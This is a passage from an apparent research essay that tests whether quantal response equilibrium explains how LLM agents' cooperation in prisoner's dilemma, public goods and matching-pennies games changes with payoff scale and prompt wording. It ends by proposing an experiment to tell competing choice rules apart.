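| 4 | 100 | 0 | 10 | 72 | 72 |
| 6 | 100 | 0 | 2 | 48 | 56 |
| 8 | 100 | 0 | 2 | 38 | 56 |
| 9 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 48 | 38 |
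| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 26 |

All five cooperated less when defecting gained more, as one would expect if agents make fewer of the mistakes that lose more points. But raising x also reduces the benefit of cooperating to rebuild trust in a repeated game, because mutual cooperation earns each player 10 − x points more per round than mutual defection. The agents may have cooperated less for this reason as much as because they made fewer mistakes.

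When x is 10, mutual cooperation earns no more points than mutual defection, so the usual reason to cooperate disappears, and cooperating in a round loses 10 points. Claude, GPT-4o and Llama still each cooperated in all 50 opening moves. GPT-5 cooperated in 8, down from 48 when x was 9. The loss from cooperating had grown by only one point, so GPT-5 was probably responding to the lack of any gain from mutual cooperation. Gemini's opening cooperation declined more gradually, from 50 out of 50 at x = 0 to 24 at x = 8 and 5 at x = 9, but rose to 14 at x = 10.

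At the other extreme, when x is 0, a player earns the same in that round from either action, but the models did not act as if they were indifferent. All five always cooperated in the opening round, and all except Llama almost always defected if the opponent had just exploited them. They seem to have been following rules about trust and retaliation that determined their choices even when the payoffs were equal.

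Such behaviour can be irregular. In response to exploitation, Llama cooperated every time at x = 0, 10 per cent of the time at x = 5 and 94 per cent of the time at x = 10.

Pal and colleagues also changed the value of future rounds, while keeping the payoff table fixed, by telling the models that the game would end after each round with a certain probability. Gemini cooperated in 49 of 50 opening moves when this probability was 1 per cent, but in 10 of 50 when it was 50 per cent. Claude, GPT-4o and Llama cooperated in all 50 opening moves at both probabilities.

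In a further test, pairs of models played exactly ten rounds and knew this from the start. Each player earned 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 5 and the other player 0. Defecting in the last round therefore gained a player 1 or 2 points, depending on the other's move. Only GPT-5 defected in that round, after cooperating in the first nine. The other four models cooperated in every round. If they cared only about their own points, cooperating in the last round was a small mistake that they made in every game.

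### Other tests of the payoff gap

Huynh and colleagues varied the payoff gap in a public goods game. In each of ten rounds, three agents decided whether to pay 10 points into a common pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by a factor r and divided it equally among all three, whether or not they had paid. A contributor therefore gets back 10r/3 points from its own contribution and loses 10(1 − r/3):

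| Factor, r | Lost by contributing | Gained by the other two together |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 6.33 | 7.33 |
| 2.0 | 3.33 | 13.33 |
| 2.9 | 0.33 | 19.33 |

Contributing is always a mistake for an agent that cares only about its own payoff in that round. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large all contributed more often when r was higher, in both English and Vietnamese and in most rounds. Mistakes were thus more common when they lost the agent fewer points, but a generous agent would also contribute more at a higher r, because the same 10 points would help the others more.

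An instruction to be generous seems to matter a great deal here. When the prompt called the agents selfish, they contributed at most about 2 per cent of the time, so the response to r must have come almost entirely from agents that the prompt called cooperative.

Lorè and Heydari (2023), in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern in an older model, GPT-4, which defected less often as cooperation became more rewarding.

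In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) propose that agents change their behavior suddenly rather than gradually as the stakes rise. They studied Gemini agents that chose production quantities in a market and often tried to match their competitors. They inferred from the agents' written reasoning that an agent stops matching once doing so would cost it more than a certain amount of profit. However, they did not vary this cost in a controlled experiment, and they fitted their formula to the same games they had based it on.

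### Changing only the words

A sentence in the prompt can affect a model's choices more than any of these payoff changes. Pal and colleagues added one of nine short sentences to their prompt while keeping the payoffs at 3, 0, 5 and 1. The table paraphrases some of these sentences and shows how many of the 50 opening moves were cooperative with each.

| Added instruction | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 |
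|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 41 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Maximize your own points | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Focus on winning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 49 | 50 |
| Exploit the other agent fully | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 11 |
| Play like a professional | 50 | 42 | 49 | 50 | 50 |
| Behave like a saint | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o stopped cooperating entirely on their opening moves when given an added instruction to maximize their total points, even though the original prompt already stated that this total was their final reward.

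This change did not necessarily make them better at earning points. Without the extra sentence, GPT-4o starts by cooperating but never cooperates again once either player has defected. Against that strategy, an agent that always defects earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, while an agent that always cooperates earns 3 per round. The cooperator's total is higher from the third round on. The instruction seems to have led the models to pick the action that earns more in a single round, even when it lowers their total.

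The nine sentences give the agent a goal or an attitude. None mentions the importance of the decision, so they don't directly test the effect of stating the stakes in words. A direct test would need to keep the goal the same and add, for example, a warning that a mistake would have serious consequences.

Changing the unit of payment from "points" to "dollars" comes closer to changing the stakes, because dollars suggest something more valuable. According to Pal and colleagues, GPT-4 played the prisoner's dilemma consistently when Akata and colleagues made this change. The story around a game can matter more. Lorè and Heydari gave models the same games in different settings and found more cooperation in a story about friends sharing something than in most others. But such a story changes what seems appropriate as well as how much seems to be at stake.

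Yao and colleagues found a similar effect of instructions in their market games. Agents moved towards the Nash equilibrium when instructed to maximize profit in the current round only, but cooperated when the prompt described a game of several rounds and explained how cooperation could raise everyone's profit. The wording of a prompt can thus change which choices count as mistakes, even when the payoffs stay the same.

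### Which models the evidence covers

None of the models in these experiments is among the strongest available in December 2026. The five main models that Han and colleagues tested are either small, fast versions or versions without reasoning. Pal and colleagues used models from 2024 and 2025, and Huynh and colleagues used models from 2024. The studies that fitted QRE, or its extension with levels of reasoning, also mostly used models from 2024 and 2025.

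A company's newer models may behave quite differently from its older ones. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models in 38 games. Over four generations, cooperation by OpenAI's models fell from 50.3 to 1.5 per cent, while cooperation by Google's rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent. In games with a known final round, Anthropic's most advanced models still cooperated in that round 57 per cent of the time, so greater capability had not eliminated this apparent mistake.

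Testing whether stronger models respond to scale would be cheap. Han and colleagues spent less than $160 on all their games, including pilots and failed runs. Testing models that reason at length before each move would cost more, but it would also show whether reasoning removes the large swings at small scale factors.

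## Whether the predicted error pattern matches the evidence

Han and colleagues measured cooperation at ten payoff scales but did not fit QRE to the results. The new calculations here put the published rates into the logit equations, starting with the simplest version of QRE and then adding what a defender of it could reasonably add.

### If agents count only their own penalties

For two agents who care only about their own penalties, cooperating loses s(4 − 2p) points, so the earlier equation for their cooperation rate p becomes

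p = 1 / (1 + e^(λs(4 − 2p))).

The table compares the solution for λ = 0.1 per penalty point with the lowest and highest cooperation rates among the five models.

| Scale factor, s | QRE, λ = 0.1 | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 49.9% | 27.4% | 79.2% |
| 0.1 | 49.2% | 37.9% | 69.4% |
| 1 | 42.2% | 41.6% | 80.9% |
| 2 | 34.0% | 42.7% | 91.0% |
| 5 | 13.4% | 41.9% | 85.5% |
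| 10 | 1.9% | 42.2% | 87.7% |
| 100 | practically 0% | 39.9% | 73.4% |
| 1,000 | practically 0% | 40.1% | 86.5% |

Changing λ doesn't improve the fit much. No λ can produce a cooperation rate above one half in this game, yet 27 of the 50 observed rates are above it. The rates below one half don't fit a constant λ either. Grok's 27.4 per cent at s = 0.01 requires a λ of about 28. With that λ, Grok should have cooperated about once in 80,000 choices at s = 0.1, but it cooperated 44 per cent of the time.

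The agents played ten rounds, but this does not change the prediction if they make a quantal response at each decision, as McKelvey and Palfrey assumed in 1998 when they extended QRE to games with several stages. The equation applies directly to the tenth round and has only one solution, so the agents cooperate at the rate it gives whatever happened before. Since play in the ninth round cannot affect the tenth, the same equation applies to the ninth and, by backward induction, to every earlier round.

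Cooperation should thus be equally common in every round and should not depend on earlier moves. In the experiment it did depend on them. Claude was 24 percentage points more likely to cooperate after its partner had cooperated than after its partner had defected, and 29 points more likely after cooperating itself than after defecting. (These estimates pool all the prompts, so part of the dependence may come from lasting differences between prompts.)

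### If agents also care about their partner

Suppose an agent minimizes its own penalty plus α times its partner's. Against a cooperator, cooperating adds 2 points to the agent's own penalty and takes 8 off the partner's, so it pays if 8α is greater than 2, or α is above 1/4. Against a defector, it adds 4 points and takes off 6, so it pays if α is above 2/3. If the partner cooperates with probability p, the advantage of cooperating is sD, where

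D = (6α − 4) + (2 + 2α)p,

and the logit response makes the log-odds of cooperating, ln(p/(1 − p)), equal to λsD.

Cooperation rates above one half are now possible. Two agents who weigh both penalties equally (α = 1) and have λ = 0.1 cooperate 61 per cent of the time at s = 1 and 99.7 per cent of the time at s = 10. But as s approaches zero, so do the log-odds of cooperating, whatever α is. If "You are selfish" and "You are cooperative" work by changing α, the choice of instruction should matter less as the penalties shrink, and the cooperation rate should approach one half under both.

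The instructions made a large difference to cooperation even at the smallest scale, s = 0.01. Qwen cooperated 93 per cent of the time with the selfish instruction and 3 per cent with the cooperative one. Grok's rates differed by 45 percentage points and Gemini's by 34.

A very large λ could explain such differences, because play would still be far from random at s = 0.01. But errors would also have to become much rarer as s grew. Qwen's 93 per cent corresponds to log-odds of about 2.5. Multiplying the penalties by ten should raise this to about 25, or one defection in 70 billion choices. Qwen actually defected about 4 per cent of the time at s = 0.1, 23 per cent at s = 1 and 31 per cent at s = 1,000.

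The failure isn't a reason to leave concern for others out of models of these agents. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) had agents play three social dilemmas with 24 personas. They jointly estimated how much the agents valued their own payoff, other players' payoffs, equality and the environment, along with the agents' precision, their tendency to repeat their last action and their rate of lapses, which are choices that ignore the payoffs. The joint model predicted new choices better than more restricted models or a model of optimal planning did, and models fitted to one dilemma had some success in the others. But the dilemmas differ in structure, so this success does not establish that precision stays constant when one game's payoffs grow.

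### If part of the prompt does not scale

The story and the persona line stay the same while the penalties grow. A simple way to include them is to add a fixed bias b to the log-odds of cooperating:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = b + λsD.

At small s the bias dominates, so any cooperation rate is possible, and the rate can differ between instructions. This removes the problem at s = 0.01. It also allows the effect of an instruction to reverse a single time as s rises, if the bias favours cooperation under one instruction and the payoffs favour it under the other.

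The data depart from the prediction at stakes above the reversal. For a given partner, the model makes the log-odds of cooperating linear in s. At s = 0.1, Claude's log-odds of cooperating were 1.0 lower with the cooperative instruction than with the selfish one. At s = 0.25 they were 0.9 higher. A line through these two points reaches a difference of about 10 at s = 1, where at least one instruction should therefore have led to a cooperation rate within 1 percentage point of 0% or 100%. The observed difference was 0.7 at s = 1 and only 0.9 at s = 1,000.

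These log-odds come from averages over five languages, which can hide the certainty that the theory predicts within each language. For example, with the selfish instruction, GPT cooperated 60 per cent of the time at s = 1,000, but it would have had the same average if it had always cooperated in three languages and never in the other two.

Han and colleagues report rates by persona and by language, but not for each persona within each language. The language rates still limit what those finer rates can be. Each is the average of two equally common personas, so if both personas' rates are within 5 points of 0 or 100, their average must be within 5 points of 0, 50 or 100. At s = 1,000, the models cooperated this often (in per cent):

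| | English | French | Vietnamese | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46 | 40 | 23 | 56 | 36 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 76 | 74 | 63 | 65 | 49 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 60 | 61 | 73 | 73 | 74 |
| Qwen3 235B | 46 | 33 | 42 | 47 | 38 |
| Grok 4.20 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 66 | 69 |

Only seven of the 25 rates meet this condition. In the other 18, at least one persona still played unpredictably after a 100,000-fold increase in the penalties. If agents also responded with certainty to their partner's persona, averages near 25 and 75 would be possible too, but 12 rates would still not fit.

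Play within single games also did not become more predictable as the stakes rose. The share of games in which an agent chose the same action in all ten rounds fell from 46 per cent at s = 0.01 to 38 per cent at s = 1,000. An agent that reliably copied its partner could switch actions and still be predictable, but only Grok moved closer to the simple rules, such as tit-for-tat, that Han and colleagues compared the games with. Qwen departed from the nearest rule in 0.3 rounds per game at the smallest scale and 1.1 at the largest.

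Grok reaches near-certainty in three languages, but not in a way the formula allows. In English, its cooperation rate was 100 per cent at s = 10, 72 per cent at s = 100 and 100 per cent at s = 1,000. If the partner always cooperates, the formula requires the log-odds of cooperation at s = 100 to lie between those at the other two scales, which are both very high, so the rate should not have dipped.

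If α is between 1/4 and 2/3, cooperating is better against a cooperator and defecting is better against a defector. One of the QRE then still has intermediate cooperation rates at very large s, but it requires each agent to predict the other's rate very accurately. With α = 0.45, λ = 0.1 and s = 1,000, both agents cooperate about 45 per cent of the time in this equilibrium. If one of them expected the other to cooperate 1 percentage point more often, its own rate would rise to 94 per cent. A model reading a one-page prompt is unlikely to forecast its partner that accurately.

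Lapses, as in the model of Abels and colleagues, could also keep play uncertain at large scales. But if Claude prefers defecting in Vietnamese and cooperates only in lapses, half of which would produce cooperation, its 23 per cent cooperation rate implies that 46 per cent of its choices were lapses. With that many lapses, the theory becomes the noisy Nash model, in which errors do not depend on the payoffs.

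### Whether the test is fair to QRE

A defender of QRE could object that it is mainly a theory of one-shot games. Goeree and colleagues note that applying it to repeated games is more complicated, and that people cooperate more in a ten-round dilemma with a fixed partner than with changing partners. In an experiment by James Andreoni and John Miller, people with changing partners, for whom each round was close to a one-shot game, cooperated 10 to 20 per cent of the time in most rounds. Logit QRE with λ = 0.4 predicts about 15 per cent. The objection to the dilemma data is therefore partly right, and a one-shot test is better.

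Foster's matching-pennies games provide one. Raising the base prize tenfold changed no model's average choice share by more than 4.4 percentage points. Such an average could hide opposite changes in different games, so it helps to look at a single case. When Row's multiplier was 8, Gemma, answering immediately as Column, chose Left this often:

| Base prize | Left |
|---|---|
| $10 | 20.8% |
| $100 | 39.8% |
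| $1,000 | 24.8% |

In the $100 game, Gemma chose Top 92 per cent of the time as Row, so choosing Left as Column against that play was a mistake that lost about $85 on average. At $10, the odds that Gemma chose Right over Left as Column were 3.8 to 1. If precision is constant and Gemma's forecast of Row's play stays the same, the odds at $100 should be those odds raised to the tenth power, or about 640,000 to 1, but they were 1.5 to 1.

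As the prize grew, Left became more common and then rarer again. Gemma's habit of choosing particular letters or list positions does not explain this, because it adds a fixed bias to each prompt version, and Left should still become rarer in every version as the prize grows.

The other objection is that λ need not be constant. If λ can differ at each scale, the simple equation fits Claude's average cooperation rates perfectly, because all of them are below one half. Claude's λ then falls from 11.8 at s = 0.01 to 0.000125 at s = 1,000, a factor of about 94,000, while the penalties grow by a factor of 100,000. The product λs, which determines the choices, stays between 0.06 and 0.16 at all ten scales.

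Saying that the precision, λ, falls in proportion as the payoffs grow is equivalent to saying that choices do not depend on the scale of the payoffs. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) calls λ a "reduced-form fit statistic" because it summarizes how sharply choices follow a chosen measure of payoff and need not describe how the language model decides. The paper also reports λ multiplied by the average range of payoffs in a decision. This product does not depend on the payoff units, so it is better suited to comparing games, but it cannot predict how choices change when the payoffs grow.

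### A rule that ignores scale

The normalized logit and Luce's rule both predict that each model's cooperation rate stays the same at every scale. If agents count only their own penalties, neither rule can predict a rate above one half, so fitting Gemini, GPT and Grok requires adding concern for the partner or a fixed bias. With either addition, the rules predict a constant rate at whatever level best fits the data.

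The next table compares this flat line with own-penalty QRE, each with one adjustable number per model. The typical error is the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and observed rates, in percentage points.

| Model | QRE with the best constant λ | The same rate at every scale |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 13 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 26 | 6 |
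| Qwen3 235B | 6 | 3 |
| Grok 4.20 | 29 | 20 |

For GPT, Gemini and Grok, the best-fitting λ is zero, so QRE does no better than a coin toss. The flat line fits all five models better than QRE does, partly because it can lie above one half. This is not needed for Claude and Qwen, where the line fits better because it does not vary with scale.

Experiments that change relative payoffs also favour a rule of this kind. When Foster let six models reason before answering, each chose Top as Row about half the time with a multiplier of 2 and 95 to 99.7 per cent of the time with a multiplier of 8. The base prize had no comparable effect. The models thus responded strongly to how one prize compared with the others but hardly at all to the size of all the prizes together. (At a multiplier of 2, they mostly chose whichever action came first in the list, so the even split was not random play.)

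Payoff gaps also matter across a much wider range of games. Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026), in *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, had four open-weight models play all 144 two-action games in which each player ranks the four outcomes from 1 to 4 without ties. For each game they calculated how much better the action recommended by game theory was than the alternative, assuming the opponent chose at random. The three models that answered without reasoning responded to this gap about twice as steeply as humans did, and chose at chance when it was zero. The result supports quantal response, but it cannot distinguish the logit from Luce's rule because every game used the same numbers from 1 to 4.

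A flat line is still only an approximation. The permutation tests in the dilemma experiment found an effect of scale in every model, and the line fits Grok poorly, with a typical error of 20 points. The effect of the persona instructions also changed with scale, even where the average rate did not. Something in the prompt other than the relative payoffs must therefore have influenced the choices.

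### What else could explain the changes with scale

Han and colleagues suggest four explanations, which may all be partly right: text that does not scale, the way models represent numbers, differences in post-training, and a distorted version of the human response to stakes.

If the instruction text adds a fixed bias that does not grow with the penalties, that would explain why persona instructions matter most when the penalties are tiny, but their influence should also almost disappear long before s = 1,000. In Qwen, the difference between the two instructions shrank only from 90 points at s = 0.01 to 57 at s = 1,000. In Claude and Gemini, it did not shrink at all between s = 0.25 and s = 1,000.

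The way models represent numbers fits better with where the changes occurred. Most of them were at or below s = 1, where some or all of the printed penalties are fractions or single digits. Payoffs below 1 are rare in texts about rewards, and models split them into different tokens from whole numbers. Adding a third decimal place made almost no difference to Gemini, which counts against the simplest version of this idea, but that test covered only one model and one small change in format.

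More specifically, some models may treat small decimals as scores, where a higher number is better. Cooperating gives an agent the larger printed number whatever its partner does (10 instead of 6, or 2 instead of 0). A selfish agent that misread penalties as scores would therefore cooperate. A cooperative agent that made the same mistake would defect, because that gives its partner the larger number. Consistent with this explanation, all five models cooperated more with the selfish instruction at the two smallest scales. Huynh and colleagues had already suspected that Claude was seeking larger penalties at s = 0.1 in Vietnamese. Asking the model which outcome is best for it would be an easy way to check this conjecture.

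Post-training could explain why models differ. Qwen and Grok reversed the persona instruction at every scale, which may reflect how their developers taught them to follow instructions. Post-training is less useful for explaining why a single model's behavior changes with scale, since the model has the same training at every scale. It could explain such a change only if it had taught the model to treat different numbers differently.

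Han and colleagues propose comparing a model before and after this training. Ferraz and colleagues made such a comparison with Qwen2.5 and found that the two versions made almost the same choices, although the instruction-tuned version relied more on its internal representation of the payoff gap. But the games used a single payoff scale, and the main comparison had no persona instruction, so the results don't show whether training changes how a model responds to the payoff scale or to persona instructions.

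Scale shifted the models' behavior in different directions, so the least convincing explanation on its own is that they learned their response to stakes from human writing.

Models may also respond to associations with particular amounts. Grok's dip at s = 100 and Gemma's more frequent choice of Left at $100 do not look like responses to the size of the payoffs. Two cases are too few to support a conclusion, but an experiment on scale should use several amounts, not only a low and a high one.

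### An experiment to separate the rules

Existing experiments do not settle how the agent predicts its opponent will play, whether it gives weight to the opponent's payoff, or how it interprets the payoff numbers. A one-shot game against a simple computer program would remove the first two uncertainties if the prompt stated that the program plays Left or Right with equal probability and earns nothing. Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves likewise held the opponents' behaviour fixed when they raised a participant's own prize.

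The agent chooses between two options with neutral labels. Option B pays $4 if the program plays Left and $16 if it plays Right, for an average of $10. Option A pays $20 against Left. Against Right it pays $4 in the narrow version, for an average of $12, and $8 in the wide version, for an average of $14. The experimenter then doubles every amount in both versions. This crosses the payoff gap with the scale:

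| | Original amounts | Doubled amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | $12 or $10, gap $2 | $24 or $20, gap $4 |
| Wide | $14 or $10, gap $4 | $28 or $20, gap $8 |

The doubled narrow game and the original wide game both have a payoff gap of $4, so logit QRE with constant precision predicts the same choices in both. A rule that ignores scale predicts the same choices in the doubled narrow game as in the original narrow game.

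To compare the rules, suppose that the agent chooses A 60 per cent of the time in the original narrow game, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.41. Each rule then predicts these log-odds of choosing A:

| Rule | How it sets the log-odds | Narrow | Wide | Narrow, doubled | Wide, doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit, constant precision | λ × gap | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1.62 |
| Logit with a fixed bias* | b + λ × gap | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 1.01 |
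| Logit on normalized payoffs | λ × gap ÷ payoff range | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| Luce's rule, power version | λ × ln(ratio of averages) | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Noisy beliefs** | chance that the forecast favours A | 0.41 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.99 |
| Noisy Nash | fixed | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

The bias accounts for half of the log-odds in the original narrow game. This assumes that the agent misjudges the program's stated probabilities, with normally distributed noise in the log-odds.

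Doubling the amounts distinguishes both logit rules with constant precision from the rest. The wide games then distinguish noisy Nash from the rules that respond to payoff gaps. Luce's rule and the normalized logit make such similar predictions here that telling them apart would take further games. Curved utility would weaken the effect of doubling but not remove it. With r = 0.43, the value Goeree and colleagues used for people, doubling every amount would multiply the log-odds by about 1.5.

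This design tests how agents respond to payoffs but not whether they forecast other players correctly, which QRE also assumes. If QRE's response formula fails even when the agent knows the opponent's probabilities, there is little point in using the same formula to test for equilibrium.

Presenting the same payoffs once in dollars and once in cents would separate a payoff's value from its printed number. A logit agent that responds to value should choose the same way in both versions. If it responds to the printed number, its log-odds of choosing the better option should rise from 0.41 in dollars to 41 in cents, which makes that choice practically certain. If the choices change without becoming more accurate, that would suggest the format matters in some other way.

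A version of the game without amounts would show whether the agent needs numbers. Han and colleagues suggest describing each outcome only by its rank, such as "the best possible outcome for you". Ranks alone do not determine which option has the higher average payoff in the game with the program, so this version needs a game with a dominant action, such as the prisoner's dilemma. An agent that makes the same errors with ranks as with small, medium and large penalties is probably not using the size of the penalties.

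The experimenter could then add back the story or a persona line, one at a time, to measure how much each changes the response to scale. Running the experiment on the original and instruction-tuned versions of one open-weight model would show whether instruction tuning affects the results. Before each game, the experimenter should ask the model in a separate conversation which outcome is best for the agent, to catch models that interpret the payoffs in reverse.

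### Probabilities and sample size

For open-weight models that answer immediately, the experimenter should read the probabilities of the two labels directly and average the log-odds, not the probabilities, across prompt versions. Suppose that a model's order bias adds 3 to the log-odds of whichever option comes first, and the payoffs add 0.4 to the log-odds of A. The log-odds of A are then 3.4 when A comes first and −2.6 when it comes second, and their average is 0.4, the effect of the payoffs. Averaging the two probabilities, 97 and 7 per cent, gives 52 per cent, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.07 rather than 0.4.

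When the experimenter can't see the probabilities, or the model reasons before it answers, the only option is to count replies. In the dilemma with λ = 0.1, doubling the penalties should lower the cooperation rate from 42 to 34 per cent. To detect a difference of this size at the 5 per cent significance level with 80 per cent power, the number of choices needed in each condition is approximately

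n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.42 × 0.58 + 0.34 × 0.66) / (0.42 − 0.34)²,

or about 570. With twelve prompt versions, that is 48 replies to each. The 120 replies that Foster collected per decision problem from commercial models would reliably detect only a drop of about 17 points from 42 per cent.

Larger steps take far fewer choices to detect. With penalties five times the original, cooperation should fall to 13 per cent, and about 35 choices per condition would be enough to detect that. But a large step would show only that cooperation had fallen, while a series of small steps could show whether the log-odds rise in proportion to the payoffs.

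The formula also assumes that each reply adds independent information about the condition. This assumption fails if a model answers each prompt version the same way nearly every time, as several of Foster's models did. More replies to the same twelve prompts would then add very little information, so the experimenter would need more prompt versions.
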